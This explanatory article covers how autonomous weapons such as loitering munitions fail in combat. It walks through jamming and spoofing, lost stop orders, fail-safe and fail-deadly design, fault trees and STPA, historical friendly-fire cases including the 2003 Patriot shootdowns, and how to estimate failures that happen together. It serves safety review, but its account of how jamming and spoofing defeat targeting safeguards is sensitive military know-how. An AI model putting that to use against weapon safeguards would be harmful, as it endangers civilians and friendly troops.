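# How autonomous weapons fail in combat: jamming, lost stop orders and fail-safe design

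## What an autonomous weapon depends on and what it means to fail safe

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which has governed American policy on such weapons since 2012. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quote the directive and point out that its test depends on the human's role in targeting, not on the type of machine.

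Fail-safe design means building a machine so that a failure leads to a safe state, one in which the machine poses an acceptable risk. Railway engineers have practised it for well over a century. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a leaking pipe puts them on. Fail-safe design is harder for a weapon, because a weapon is meant to destroy things and the enemy is trying to make it fail. Enemy jamming can cut a drone's satellite navigation and its link to its operator at the same time, leaving the operator unable to call it off. What the drone does next depends on choices its designers and crew made before launch.

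### One munition from launch to impact

A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target with its warhead. In an invented example with illustrative numbers, a crew launches one from behind their own lines to destroy armoured vehicles. It flies 30 kilometres to a search area five kilometres across, where it can circle for forty minutes. A village lies just outside the area.

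Before launch, the crew sets the boundary of the search area, the kinds of target and the time at which the search ends. These settings fix the engagement permission, which is the set of attack actions the software may carry out without new human input. The weapon already depends on its battery, which powers the motor, the computer, the radio and the fuze electronics. It also depends on the fuze, the device that sets off the warhead, to keep the warhead unable to detonate while the crew handles the munition and while it climbs away over their heads. Arming, the change that makes the warhead able to detonate, comes later in the flight.

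The munition needs to navigate on the way out. Satellite signals give it a position. Motion sensors can track its movement without them for a while, though their error grows, and a camera can compare the ground with a stored map. The software also uses the position to work out whether a vehicle is inside the permitted area. If the position is wrong by two kilometres, the boundary is wrong by two kilometres too, and the village may fall inside it.

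The command link carries orders to the munition and its status back to the operator throughout the flight. The operator uses it to watch the camera picture, move the search area or send a stop order, which is an emergency directive to abort, recall or disarm a weapon after launch. This munition has no separate channel for stop orders, so the operator cannot send one if the command link is lost.

Over the search area, the weapon depends mainly on its sensors and target recognition software. The software compares camera images with examples from its training and produces a label and a score for how good the match is. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst interviewed in *Without GPS and constant communication* by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes the process similarly and adds that such a system does not understand a situation as an operator does. The software can give a high score to a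 tractor under a tarpaulin and a low score to a tank under a camouflage net.

The munition then dives, steering by its own camera and often flying too low for radio signals to reach it. The fuze has to set off the warhead at impact. If it fails, the armed warhead is left unexploded on the ground.

These parts can fail together. A flat battery disables all of them, and jamming can block both the command link and satellite navigation because both rely on radio. Engineers call the failure of two or more parts from one shared cause a common-cause failure. Such failures are the central difficulty with stop orders, because the operator most needs to send one when something else has already gone wrong.

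### Faults, failures, hazards and mishaps

Safety engineers distinguish between four words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a defect, such as a cracked joint in the munition's antenna lead. A failure is the loss of a function, as when the shock of launch opens the crack and the receiver stops picking up signals. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, in this case an armed munition circling near a village when nobody can call it off. A mishap is the unintended harm itself, such as the munition hitting a farm lorry, so the term excludes the destruction of an enemy tank that the crew meant to hit.

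Most faults never get that far. In combat, the chain can also start without a fault. Jamming, which is interference that stops a receiver from picking up a wanted signal, makes even a receiver with no faults fail. A reliability record from peacetime flying is therefore a poor guide to how often the munition will lose its link at the front.

Jamming leaves a munition without a satellite position, but its software can usually detect the loss and switch to a response that the designers prepared. Spoofing makes the receiver accept a false signal, so the munition has the wrong position and a safeguard triggered by signal loss never starts.

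### Who approves the attack

Engineers grade a weapon's autonomy by the human's role in an attack. With a semi-autonomous weapon, or "man-in-the-loop", the operator approves each attack. With a supervised weapon, or "man-on-the-loop", the attack goes ahead unless the operator steps in. A fully autonomous weapon needs no approval and allows for no supervision during the attack. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone and missile maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses both the man-in-the-loop and man-on-the-loop arrangements, but she thinks a human should make the final decision.

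Losing the command link has opposite effects on semi-autonomous and supervised munitions. A semi-autonomous munition does not attack because it cannot receive the operator's approval, while a supervised one goes ahead because it cannot receive a veto. Jamming therefore makes a supervised weapon fully autonomous unless its designers have built in something that stops it.

### A safe state depends on the task

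The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk for the current mode and environment. By this definition, an armed weapon is unsafe in storage but safe, "except to the enemy", while it engages a target.

The munition's safe state changes several times within an hour, so a designer cannot define just one. In its crate, the munition is safe when the warhead cannot detonate and the battery powers nothing. When it flies over its crew, the warhead must still be unarmed, but the motor must run so that the munition does not fall on them. In the last second of the dive, the safe state is an armed warhead on course for the right vehicle.

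Losing the link over the search area is the difficult case because a munition in the air can't simply stop. A train can stop almost anywhere and be fairly safe, but if a munition's motor cuts out, several kilograms of explosive fall on whatever lies below.

Besides fail-safe, engineers use two other terms for what a machine does after a fault. A fail-operational machine keeps working, usually because it carries spares. An airliner, for example, has several flight computers that check one another. In a fail-deadly system, the failure itself triggers the attack, a principle best known from nuclear deterrence.

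One munition can combine these designs, with fail-operational steering and a fail-safe fuze, so a single label for the whole weapon can mislead. Suppose the munition loses its link and completes the mission on its own software. Its maker can fairly call that fail-operational. It is also fail-safe only if an attack without an operator poses an acceptable risk in that place, which spare computers cannot ensure. If the software treats the lost link as permission for an attack that it would otherwise have withheld, the weapon is fail-deadly.

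### Acting wrongly and failing to act

The munition can act when it should not, by diving on a tractor or detonating in its launch tube. It can also fail to act when it should, by circling over a tank until the battery runs out or hitting the tank with a fuze that doesn't work. Safety reviewers worry mainly about the first kind of failure, but commanders in combat worry at least as much about the second because their soldiers are counting on the strike.

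Making wrongful attacks rarer often makes missed targets more common. As an illustration, software with a low threshold on its recognition score might accept 90 of every 100 armoured vehicles as targets, but also 10 of every 100 tractors. At a higher threshold, it might accept 60 armoured vehicles and one tractor. Raising the threshold would then cut wrongful attacks by nine tenths but quadruple missed targets, from 10 to 40. The proportion of correct targets also depends on how many of each vehicle are on the ground. If the cameras pass over 5 armoured vehicles and 100 tractors, the low threshold gives an average of 4.5 correct targets and 10 wrong ones, so most of what the software would attack is tractors. The high threshold gives an average of 3 correct targets and 1 wrong one.

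The same trade appears in hardware. Suppose that two sensors in the fuze each report whether a launch has taken place, and that each makes either kind of error, a false report or a missed launch, once in 100 times (again illustrative). If arming requires both sensors to agree, a false arming needs two false reports:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

But now either sensor can block a proper arming by missing the launch:

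1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or about 1 in 50.

If either sensor alone is enough to arm the warhead, the two figures are swapped. The calculation also requires the sensors to err independently, which they would not do if one hard knock affected both.

A better camera or more varied training images can reduce both errors, and bad weather can increase both. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a Swedish company's account of a winter drone test, acknowledges that its recognition models had difficulty with low-contrast terrain and heavy fog. But once the munition is built and fog has set in, the threshold is almost the only thing anyone can still adjust, and moving it reduces one error while increasing the other.

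### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and nearly all of them depend on a continuous link to a human. Bondar and Mande call this link the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can break it, and most drones then fall or drift off course. Relying on human control also requires many people, with three to six needed for a single strike by a small piloted drone.

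To a commander, jamming looks like a failure to act, because the munition reaches the target but the approval never arrives. Moving recognition and steering on board fixes this, but it also removes the operator's chance to prevent a wrongful attack. Autonomy therefore trades failures to act for wrongful attacks, much as a lower threshold does. One expert whom UNN interviewed gave the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own, which a system error could turn into a threat to friendly forces or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, if only to guide the drone to the target area first.

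Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Center for Naval Analyses, says in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that data aboard the drone would be the only basis for its strike decisions, which is a problem when the battlefield changes quickly. If friendly troops take the target village ten minutes after launch, the crew will know but can't update the munition's software while the command link is jammed.

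A drone that needs no link to its operator can keep operating when jamming blocks human approval, but it can still lose satellite navigation, and no stop order can reach it. Writers sometimes treat autonomy as a complete cure for jamming. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes such a drone as "essentially immune to jamming", which seems too strong.

### How far autonomy has come by late 2026

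The drone TechRadar referred to flew over a snow-covered Swedish test range in January 2026. It was part of a BAE Systems Bofors programme called ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) and carried recognition software from Scaleout. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

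People set the limits of the mission and pressed the button that began it, and a pilot stood by but never had to take over. After the button was pressed, the drone selected and engaged a target by itself, which meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

The flight is weak evidence about failing safe. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises autonomy without reliance on continuous radio links, and Tom's Hardware also says the mission needed no communication. But TechRadar reports that the connection stayed up throughout, so the flight didn't show what the drone does when a link drops halfway through an attack. One hit also can't establish a failure rate, since a drone that fails half the time would still have an even chance of succeeding on a single attempt. In a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, Scaleout did cut a connection, but to a computer in a laboratory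 in Uppsala rather than a drone. The software kept recognising objects offline and sent its records after reconnecting.

Scaleout's account of the winter test, which Tom's Hardware treats as separate from the ALMA flight, has a similar gap. Scaleout describes a mission with no operator in the loop during the pursuit and no "GPS-assisted handholding", but also lists GPS drift among the errors in the position estimates. The drone presumably still used satellite positioning for something. Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* reports that Bofors presented ALMA as a concept in January. By September there was no NATO procurement order, and ALMA had not been used in combat.

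Other armies are testing similar ideas. In Florida, also in January, one operator controlled three armed drones against three separate targets in a test publicised by the manufacturer, Auterion, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. Australian, British and American soldiers flew drone swarms that picked out targets in woodland on Salisbury Plain. One of the soldiers told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that the software was "pretty simple".

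Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser, told a webinar that Defense Daily covered that the technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise. In a CSIS paper, she and Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself. Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U, and narrower functions, such as automatic target recognition and help with navigation, are already routine in Ukraine. The paper is not quite consistent, because it later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

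Part of the confusion comes from two different standards for what counts as autonomous. Bondar and Mande mean a drone that receives a goal and then plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike it. The directive's definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets without further human action, which a far simpler machine can do. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. For a safety reviewer, the directive's lower standard matters more, because a weapon can meet it, and attack with no operator in contact, long before its software can meet Bondar's.

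## Listing what can fail and checking the list against past failures

A safety reviewer begins by listing the ways a weapon could cause harm, because engineers can't design a safeguard against a failure they haven't thought of. American weapons programmes draw up this list under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a system safety standard that groups its tasks into management, analysis, evaluation and verification. AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a reference page for defence acquisition managers, describes the standard's process as eight steps. A programme documents its approach, identifies hazards, assesses their risk, chooses measures to reduce that risk, applies them, checks that they work, obtains formal acceptance of the remaining risk and monitors risk once the weapon is in service.

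According to a briefing for the NDIA, an American defence industry association, the search for hazards has to cover hardware, software, how these connect with each other and with people, and how troops will use the weapon. Each hazard then goes into a "closed-loop" tracking system, where its entry stays open until someone records how the programme dealt with it. The last step is to update the list from experience. AcqNotes' *Element 8 "Manage Life-Cycle Risk"* includes mishap data among the changes that a programme must consider after fielding.

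The depth of the analysis depends partly on the contract. If a contract cites the standard but names no specific task, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory, according to another NDIA briefing. A programme can therefore follow all eight steps without doing the detailed analysis tasks. The current text, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amends the 2012 edition. A later NDIA briefing links the current text to the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm. According to the same briefing, a working group will recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace parts of it with civilian standards.

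### From parts to mishaps and back again

In failure mode and effects analysis, an engineer takes one part, such as the munition's antenna lead, and works out how it could fail and what would follow. A crack in the lead, for example, can keep the munition from receiving stop orders. The engineer also records how serious the result is and how anyone would notice it, then moves on to the next part. This is slow, but it catches failures in parts that people otherwise forget, such as cheap connectors.

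The method's weakness is that it usually considers one failure at a time and assumes everything else works. If the recognition software is working, the munition with the cracked lead still destroys a tank, so losing the stop order looks minor. The engineer has to ask separately what happens when the lead cracks on the same flight that the software mistakes a tractor for a tank.

Failure modes can include problems with people and data as well as broken parts. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), which examines software that advises air defence crews, includes faulty or outdated training data and crews who distrust the software. The method can cover such problems, but an analyst working from a parts list has to think to add them.

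A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst picks one mishap, puts it at the top and works down through the events that could produce it, joining them with AND where all are necessary and OR where any one is enough. Suppose the mishap is that the munition hits a farm lorry in the village outside its search area. In a simplified tree, three things must happen together:

lorry hit = misrecognition AND wrong position AND no stop order

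The last two have causes of their own:

wrong position = jamming OR sensor fault

no stop order = jamming OR cracked lead OR inattentive operator

Here "jamming" means jamming of both satellite navigation and the command link, lasting long enough for the munition's estimate of its position to drift. Substituting these causes into the top line and removing the repetition gives three ways to hit the lorry:

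- misrecognition AND jamming
- misrecognition AND sensor fault AND cracked lead
- misrecognition AND sensor fault AND inattentive operator

Engineers call each of these a minimal cut set, a combination of events just sufficient to cause the mishap. The top line seems to offer three layers of protection, but jamming removes two of them at once. Engineers use common-cause calculations to work out how much that raises the probability of the mishap.

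Unless the analyst writes "jamming" in both branches, the tree won't show that one enemy transmitter can cause two of the three failures. If the analyst writes "loss of satellite signal" in one branch and "loss of radio contact" in the other, all three failures look separate. A fault tree also covers only the mishap at its top, and a simple one ignores the order of events. Order matters because losing the link two minutes before the dive may kill someone, while losing it before launch is only a nuisance.

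### When every part works

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) describes a broader objection from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, McCarthy's supervisor at MIT. Both methods tend to treat an accident as a chain of failures, but she argues that reliable parts can still combine into an unsafe machine. Her alternative for designers, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), examines how a system is controlled. The analyst maps who or what controls each process, which commands pass down and which information comes back, then looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances.

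With a stop order, for example, the operator might fail to send it while the munition is diving on the lorry, or send it too late to have any effect. Sending it could also be unsafe, for instance if it cuts the motor while the munition is above friendly troops. If the order tells the munition to circle and wait, the operator might cancel it too soon. The analyst asks why a competent operator would do each of these things. Often the reason is an error in the process model, STPA's term for the operator's or the software's picture of what is going on.

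Suppose the operator moves the search area away from the village just after the munition has begun its dive. The software applies a new boundary only when it next starts a search, so the munition completes the dive and hits the lorry. The operator's screen shows the new boundary during the dive, so the operator sees no need for a stop order. The radio, the software and the operator have all done what the designers expected, so a failure mode analysis has no obvious row for this accident.

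STPA has gaps too. It doesn't produce probabilities. Leveson regards this as less of a loss than it sounds, because calculations of accident risk often treat starting events as independent when the same pressures contribute to several of them. That is a good reason to distrust the numbers, but a reviewer with two hundred unsafe commands still needs some way to decide which to fix first. STPA also depends on the control diagram. If the analyst leaves out a neighbouring unit that runs its own jammer, the list won't include any commands that involve it. Using all three methods is more work, but each can catch problems the others miss.

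### The Pentagon's starting list

The 2021 U.S. Department of Defense guide that supplied the definition of a safe state also offers a ready-made list for unmanned machines. Safety specialists from across the military departments wrote it to update a 2007 guide and to add autonomy and artificial intelligence to the work that MIL-STD-882E already covers. It consists mainly of 36 "precepts" for managers, operators and designers. Programmes can depart from them but should record why.

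The authors built the precepts around five example mishaps:

- abnormal operation or degraded performance
- inadvertent firing or release of a weapon
- firing on unintended targets
- damage to the machine from its own weapon
- collision

These examples apply better to a vehicle that carries weapons and returns than to a loitering munition, which is meant to collide with something and destroy itself.

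The guide then gives 13 factors that could cause a mishap. They include loss of command and control, loss of necessary communications, a machine in an erroneous state, an operator who cannot tell whether the machine's state is safe, and poor awareness of the surroundings. They also include erroneous target discrimination, unexpected contact with people and an unsafe return to base. Four further concerns relate to autonomy. Conditions on the mission may differ from the training data, and the machine may carry out an order in an illegal or unethical way, obey an unauthorised party such as the enemy, or act on criteria it worked out for itself.

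The guide's list of 13 causal factors is rather untidy. It includes inadvertent firing, which the guide also lists as a mishap, and injury to friendly troops, which is plainly an outcome. It doesn't name jamming or loss of navigation, although both could fit under broader headings. One of the design precepts is to minimise common-cause failures that carry high or serious risk, but the list takes causes one by one. The guide calls these sets of concerns a starting point for analysing a particular machine, and that seems the right way to use them.

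### A first table for the munition

Here is a short, invented table for the munition searching near the village. A real one would have hundreds of rows.

| Failure | Effect | How it shows | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming blocks the command link | The operator cannot send a stop order or move the search area | Status reports stop arriving | A lost-link response chosen before launch |
| Jamming blocks satellite navigation | The position drifts, and the boundary drifts with it | The receiver reports no signal | Motion sensors, map matching and a time limit on searching without a good position |
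| Spoofing gives a false position | The munition searches the wrong place | Perhaps only as a disagreement between sensors | A comparison of sensors, with no attack while they disagree |
| The software takes a tractor for a tank | Wrongful attack | The operator sees it on camera, if the link works | A higher recognition threshold and an operator's veto |
| The fuze arms too early | The warhead could detonate near the crew | Possibly not at all | Arming only after two separate signs of launch |
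| The fuze fails at impact | An armed warhead lies on the ground | No explosion | Self-deactivation |
| The battery fails | The munition falls wherever it is | A voltage warning, then silence | A reserve of power and a fuze that cannot fire without it |

The reviewer can test such a table against past accidents by checking whether the failures behind each one have a row and whether the safeguard in that row would have helped. Few detailed public inquiries concern loitering munitions, so the cases below mostly involve air defence, where software and crews have long had to identify targets within seconds.

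### Two allied aircraft and the Patriot

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot battery, which fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles, was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether it was friendly, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, gives this account.

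The Tornado should have answered the query through its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which replies automatically to signals from friendly forces. The inquiry concluded that the system had a fault, most probably a loss of power. Ground crew had checked it before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the crew could not follow them without knowing that the system had failed.

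There were also problems on the ground. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought the missing equipment might also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode.

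The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among the contributory factors, but here the word means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The Patriot was a semi-autonomous weapon that night, and its safeguard was the human crew, who approved the launch.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, attributes the accident to three independent failures: the automated identification, the IFF and the human in the loop. The failures do not seem to have been independent. The Patriot's software used the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the Ministry of Defence says a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the classification. The crew, trained to trust the software, then relied on its result. A dead power supply on the aircraft therefore contributed to all three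 failures, and a fault tree with three unconnected branches would have made the system look far safer than it was.

The official accounts also differ in how far back they trace the causes. U.S. Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence under existing rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, including training, the rules of engagement and the routes aircraft flew home. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. McCarthy, who re-examined the case with the accident-investigation version of Leveson's method, goes back further. His first hazard is that a friendly aircraft was within range of an air defence missile. This hazard can exist without any part failing,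 and it suggests a different remedy, which is to keep friendly aircraft out of range.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two rather different accounts of how it happened. In The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which follows Central Command's summary, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which marked the jet as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. The reports reinforced each other, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

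In Scharre's account, the Patriot displayed a false missile track, probably because of electromagnetic interference, perhaps from other radars nearby. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. Investigators could not establish why the missile then hit the F/A-18. In the other version someone gave an order to fire, whereas in Scharre's the operator may not have realised that "ready" amounted to such an order. It is unclear from the public record which version is right.

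Either version shows a gap in the munition's table. If the Post's account is correct, several people's agreement was weak evidence because they were all looking at similar radar data. If Scharre's is correct, the operator was mistaken about which mode the weapon was in, which is the sort of failure that analysts look for when they use STPA but not when they work from a parts list.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed "very poorly", as exercises had already shown. Data links between air defence systems were also weak. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but no such attacks came. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same airspace. The board wanted more operator control and safe corridors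 for returning aircraft.

### A warship and an anti-aircraft gun

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter coming in to attack. The U.S. Navy's inquiry found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported it descending. A table that lists only sensor and software faults would not have included this human error.

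Ship crews still make this mistake. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two American F/A-18s and fired at both, hitting one. Task & Purpose reports that Navy investigators blamed the captain, calling the decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent. They also found that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the incident. That finding is more useful to a designer than blaming the captain, because it implies that several safeguards failed before the captain had to decide.

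In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during a South African army exercise at Lohatlha. Published explanations range from a software error to a broken mechanical part, so the accident is poor evidence about either kind of failure. It still shows that a weapon can kill the people standing beside it. The munition's table includes the crew only under early arming, but an unarmed munition could also injure them if it veered off after launch and fell on them.

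### Drones taken for friends and for enemies

An attack drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, on 28 January 2024, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. The next day, two unnamed officials told the Associated Press that the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning to the base. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reports that the enemy drone flew in low as the American one was returning, and that nobody tried to shoot the enemy drone down. If that is right, two ordinary events coincided, and the defenders made the opposite mistake to the Patriot crews, who took friends for enemies.

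The officials called their account preliminary, and it should carry little weight as an explanation because first accounts of such events often change. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reported that when three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, all six crew survived and Central Command at first blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* soon relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at them. The change matters because a ground battery and a fighter pilot need different safeguards.

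Even a finished investigation can leave open how the defences failed. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in the same war. The Army concluded that the drone had "evaded" the defences, an unnamed official said in MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026). That could mean that nobody saw the drone, that someone saw it and misidentified it, or that the defenders fired at it and missed. Only a misidentification would resemble the early account of Tower 22.

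In Ukraine, drones are lost to fire and jamming from their own side, which are among the main causes of equipment losses at the front, according to Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics. His remarks appeared in a May 2026 Business Insider article, which the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN summarised. Soldiers often can't tell whose drone is overhead, so some shoot at anything that comes close, and some jam every radio-controlled drone in the area. Rozhkov defends this, saying it may be better to shoot down a drone-like object flying at you from less than 100 metres away.

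These losses happen when the sky is crowded, drones are hard to identify and soldiers have very little time. Nobody knows how many drones have been lost this way, and the article reports no deaths from these losses. Soldiers also cut the control cables of fibre-optic drones as a precaution, so even a link that resists jamming fails if friendly troops mistake the drone for a Russian one. Some drone crews now message neighbouring units the time and direction of a flight, and Ukraine's battle management system, Delta, has a map layer for tracking its own drones. Both measures help only if the soldier with the jammer has seen the message or the map.

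Friendly jamming affects the munition the same way enemy jamming does, but in different places. In Ukraine, the link can fail over friendly trenches as well as near the target, where designers might expect it to fail. A response to losing the link that makes sense over enemy vehicles could be disastrous over those trenches.

The cases add at least four rows to the table:

| Failure | Effect | How it shows | Safeguard |
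|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard stops working without warning | The crew relies on protection that no longer exists | It doesn't, until something else goes wrong | A check after launch and an alarm for every way the safeguard can fail |
| The operator mistakes the weapon's mode | A routine command starts an attack | The screen shows the mode, but the operator may overlook it | A separate command for attack that no routine command can trigger |
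| The operator and the software rely on the same wrong data | Human approval adds no real check | Everything seems to agree | A second source of information that doesn't share the fault |
| Friendly troops jam or shoot the munition | It loses contact or falls over its own side | It may look just like enemy action | Notice to nearby units and a lost-link response suited to friendly ground |

No list will include every possible failure. Scharre borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which is that complex machines whose parts quickly affect one another will eventually fail in ways that nobody foresaw. He also warns that many weapons of the same type can share a flaw. A table for a single munition doesn't show this, because the row for a software error looks the same whether the army owns one munition or ten thousand that run the same code.

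### What accident records cannot show

The Patriot accidents are unusual because some of the figures needed to work out a rate are public. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft, a share of 18 percent that the Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriots shot down roughly one flight in 20,500. The Defense Science Board noted that the 60 or so Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to turn up somewhere. All three comparisons are legitimate, but the share of engagements is the one to use for judging Patriot's firing decisions, and the rate per flight is the one to use for judging the danger to pilots.

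For most weapons, nobody publishes the number of failures or the number of uses. Armies investigate a munition that hits the wrong vehicle but rarely count those that circled, found nothing and came down harmlessly. For Ukraine's losses to its own side, there isn't even a count of the failures. A reviewer can use such cases to show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

Militaries keep much of the rest secret. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, and the summary did not explain how operators came to mistake a jet for a faster missile. The Army's report on the drone strike in Kuwait runs to nearly 400 pages but is heavily redacted, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. Militaries have sound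 reasons for secrecy, since a precise account of why a defence failed would help the next attacker, but without that account the designer of another weapon may repeat the fault.

The surviving evidence is also uneven. Investigators of the Tornado had its data recorder, the wreckage and witnesses from both countries, but could conclude only that a power failure was the most likely reason for the missing reply. The Defense Science Board admitted that it often had too little data to establish exact causes. A loitering munition leaves much less evidence, because a successful attack destroys its computer and jamming cuts off its status reports when they would be most useful. If it vanishes over the front, its crew may never learn whether the enemy jammed it, their own side shot it down or the battery died.

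## Estimating how often failures coincide

A fault tree shows which failures must coincide before a munition hits the wrong target. To judge the danger, a reviewer also needs to know how often they will coincide. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual failures works if the failures are independent. If the same jammer can block both a radio and a satellite receiver, multiplying can give a badly wrong estimate, usually one that makes the weapon look safer than it is.

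### When multiplying works

Let A be the failure of the command link and B the failure of satellite navigation. The probability that both fail on one mission is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where the last term is the probability of B on missions where A has happened. The two failures are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. In that case P(B given A) equals P(B), and the reviewer can simply multiply the two overall rates.

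The illustrative table below covers 1,000 missions, of which the enemy jams 300.

| Missions | Number | Link fails | Navigation fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed | 300 | 180 (60%) | 150 (50%) | 90 |
| Not jammed | 700 | 14 (2%) | 7 (1%) | 0.14 |
| All | 1,000 | 194 (19.4%) | 157 (15.7%) | about 90 (9.0%) |

Multiplying the overall rates of link failure and navigation failure gives 0.194 × 0.157 = 0.030, or 3.0 percent of missions. The actual figure is three times as high. Navigation fails on 46 percent of the missions where the link fails, compared with 15.7 percent of missions overall, because most missions with a failed link are jammed.

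The figure of 90 double failures also comes from multiplication (300 × 0.6 × 0.5), which assumes that losing the link doesn't change a jammed mission's chance of losing navigation. That may be wrong too. If some jammers are strong enough to block both and others are too weak to block either, the same failure rates could produce as many as 150 double failures. If most jammers block only one of the two, there could be as few as 30. A careful reviewer would divide the jammed missions further, for example by distance from the jammer, or report the full range of 30 to 150.

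The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. The plant had grid power, backup diesel generators and 30-foot flood walls. Scharre recounts that an earthquake cut off the grid and raised a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which came over the walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. Multiplying the chance of losing the grid by the chance of losing the generators would have given a very small number that understated the risk, because one earthquake could cause both failures.

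A stop order can look like extra protection in the same way. Suppose a reviewer counts three protections for the village outside the search area: the software's boundary, which needs a good position; the operator's ability to redirect the search, which needs the command link; and the stop order. If the reviewer gives the stop order the same failure rate as the link and multiplies all three, the result is 0.157 × 0.194 × 0.194 = 0.006, or about 6 missions in 1,000. But the stop order travels over the command link, so once the link has failed, the probability that the stop order also fails is 1. The village therefore still has no protection on 90 missions in 1,000. The stop order does help when the link works, because the operator may see the software choose a tractor and call off the attack. To protect the village on those 90 missions, a designer needs a way to end the attack that doesn't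 depend on the link.

### An allowance for causes nobody has named

A reviewer can identify jamming as a shared cause of failure and write it into the fault tree. Two parts can also fail together because of a bad batch of components or a wrong step in a maintenance manual, but the reviewer may have no data on these causes or may not have thought of them. Engineers cover them with a general allowance, most commonly the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, according to *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

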